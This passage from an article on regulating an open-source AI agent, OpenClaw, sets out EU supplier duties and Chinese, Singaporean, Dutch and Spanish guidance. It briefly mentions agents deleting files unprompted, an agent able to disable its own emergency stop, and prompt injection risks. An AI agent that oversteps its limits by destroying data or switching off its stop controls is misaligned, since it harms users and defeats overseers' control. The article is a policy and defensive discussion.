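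Finally, companies that make the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning risks on the scale of public health or society as a whole. Aerdts noted that far-reaching autonomy and the ability to operate other software may create such risks. This duty falls on a company like Anthropic or OpenAI even when someone else wrote the agent software that runs its model.

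### One agent under three suppliers

Suppose a hobbyist in Lisbon publishes an agent much like OpenClaw under the MIT licence. A non-profit foundation later takes over the project, and then a company starts selling the agent. The table shows roughly how the EU rules would apply once all are in force, assuming people use the agent for ordinary household tasks.

| Supplier | Cyber Resilience Act | Product Liability Directive | AI Act |
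|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist, free | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply | Disclosure may be required |
| Foundation, free | Light duties, no fines | Doesn't apply while the supply is non-commercial | Disclosure may be required |
| Company, as a program to install | Full duties | Applies | Disclosure required |
| Company, as a hosted service | Usually doesn't apply | Applies | Disclosure required |

The hobbyist can publish new versions as often as she likes and put a donation link on her website. According to Orrick's account of the guidance, the link doesn't make her a commercial supplier even if the donations exceed her costs, unless they are really a price for access. If she also sold a paid version, the Cyber Resilience Act would cover that version but not the free one. Volunteers who send her code aren't responsible for the product either, because she controls the releases.

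A developer would probably lose her exemption if she made users hand over personal data for a purpose such as advertising. Steve Yegge's $75,000 in fees from a cryptocurrency named after Gas Town would be a harder case, since the fees were neither donations nor payments for the software.

When the OpenClaw Foundation takes over the project, it may become an open-source steward, the European Union's term for an organisation that gives lasting support to open-source software intended for commercial use and keeps the project viable. The foundation seems to fit this description because it runs the project, and companies such as NVIDIA contribute to OpenClaw and build on it. A steward must have a written security policy and cooperate with authorities, but the authorities can't fine it for breaking the rules.

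Running a skills registry adds little to these duties, because hosting software in an open repository does not by itself make the host a distributor under the act. A foundation that lets strangers upload unchecked skills may be acting carelessly, but these rules were not written to address that problem.

A company that sells the agent as a program for customers to install has to do far more. It must assess the risks of foreseeable use as well as intended use, so saying the agent is "not meant for non-technical users" wouldn't be enough. The act also requires secure default settings, which would make it difficult to leave the sandbox off. The company must normally handle flaws for at least five years, whereas OpenClaw's slow-moving edition promises at least one month for each version. The gap is smaller than it looks, because a company may fix only its latest version if customers can upgrade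 to it for free, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *European Commission guidance on the CRA*.

The company also has to deal with prompt injection, which it can't eliminate. The guidance accepts that some risk will remain, but if the available measures can't reduce a risk enough, the company may have to change the product's design, functions or purpose. A regulator could use this to require a seller to remove one element of the lethal trifecta, for example by keeping the agent from sending anything without approval, though a hobbyist could keep publishing the unrestricted version.

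The Cyber Resilience Act covers software that runs on the customer's side, so it usually doesn't apply when a company sells the same agent as a hosted service. Customers who reach the agent through WhatsApp, for example, don't install anything from the company. But if the company gives them an app that can't work without its servers, the act covers the app and the servers together.

NIS2, a separate EU law on network security, covers cloud providers, but generally only medium-sized and larger ones. A ten-person company could therefore host agents for 100,000 people and fall outside both security laws. It would still be liable for defects, because the Product Liability Directive treats software as a product even when a company supplies it as a service, according to a recital reproduced by Lexaris. The company would be liable even if the defect were in the hobbyist's code, since a manufacturer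 is also liable for defective components it chose to build in.

There is a good case for treating volunteers leniently. Someone who earns nothing from a project can't pay for audits and five years of support, and might stop publishing if required to. Companies that profit from the code can pay, and they have to check what they build on. But an agent can do a stranger just as much harm when its developer made no money, and this arrangement protects people only when users get the software through a company. Most of OpenClaw's early users downloaded it directly.

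### What authorities did about OpenClaw

China took the firmest action. In March 2026, the government limited use of the software by state bodies and banks, citing the risk of deleted or leaked data and high energy use. These limits apply to organisations that might run the software, not to the people who write it. At the same time, local governments in several technology and manufacturing centres announced support for businesses building on OpenClaw. The two policies are compatible if the aim is to develop an industry while keeping early versions away from sensitive data, but the combination is confusing to everyone else.

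China also issued security guidance that month for users, cloud providers and developers, according to the reference list in *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026) by IMDA, Singapore's regulator for information technology and media. The IMDA document, published in May, is for people and organisations that run OpenClaw, and its stated aim is not to make them avoid such agents.

Much of IMDA's advice resembles the careful setup that OpenClaw's developers recommend, but it goes further on testing. IMDA recommends that organisations ask the agent to do things it isn't allowed to do and check that the controls stop it. It also recommends telling the agent to "clean up the folder" and confirming that it shows a preview and waits before deleting anything. Given Yue's accident, it seems sensible to run that test on a folder large enough to fill the model's context.

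IMDA also wants the emergency stop, the logs and the limits on outgoing traffic to be outside the agent's control, since an agent that can disable its own emergency stop isn't contained. It writes that accepting the risks should be "an intentional decision", not the result of default settings that someone overlooked. Developers are best placed to prevent that because they choose the defaults, but IMDA leaves it to users to tighten them.

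The Dutch data protection authority warned on 12 February about major security risks in agents such as OpenClaw and urged people not to use them on systems holding private or confidential data. Aerdts repeated the advice in April and called for great restraint.

Other data protection authorities have written about AI agents in general. Spain's authority published 81 pages of guidance on 18 February for companies that process personal data while designing or using agents, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. France's authority published a note on agents with a government advisory council on 20 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Commission for Information Technology and Civil Liberties and Council for AI*. The Spanish guidance applies to some developers, but a hobbyist whose software runs entirely on other people's computers may never process those people's data, and so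 may fall outside it.

Aerdts said that developers should design out foreseeable risks as far as possible, and that there should be a way to stop or change a system when unforeseen risks appear. OpenClaw's maintainers can address foreseeable risks by choosing safer defaults. When unforeseen risks appear, they can publish a fix, but they can't make anyone install it.
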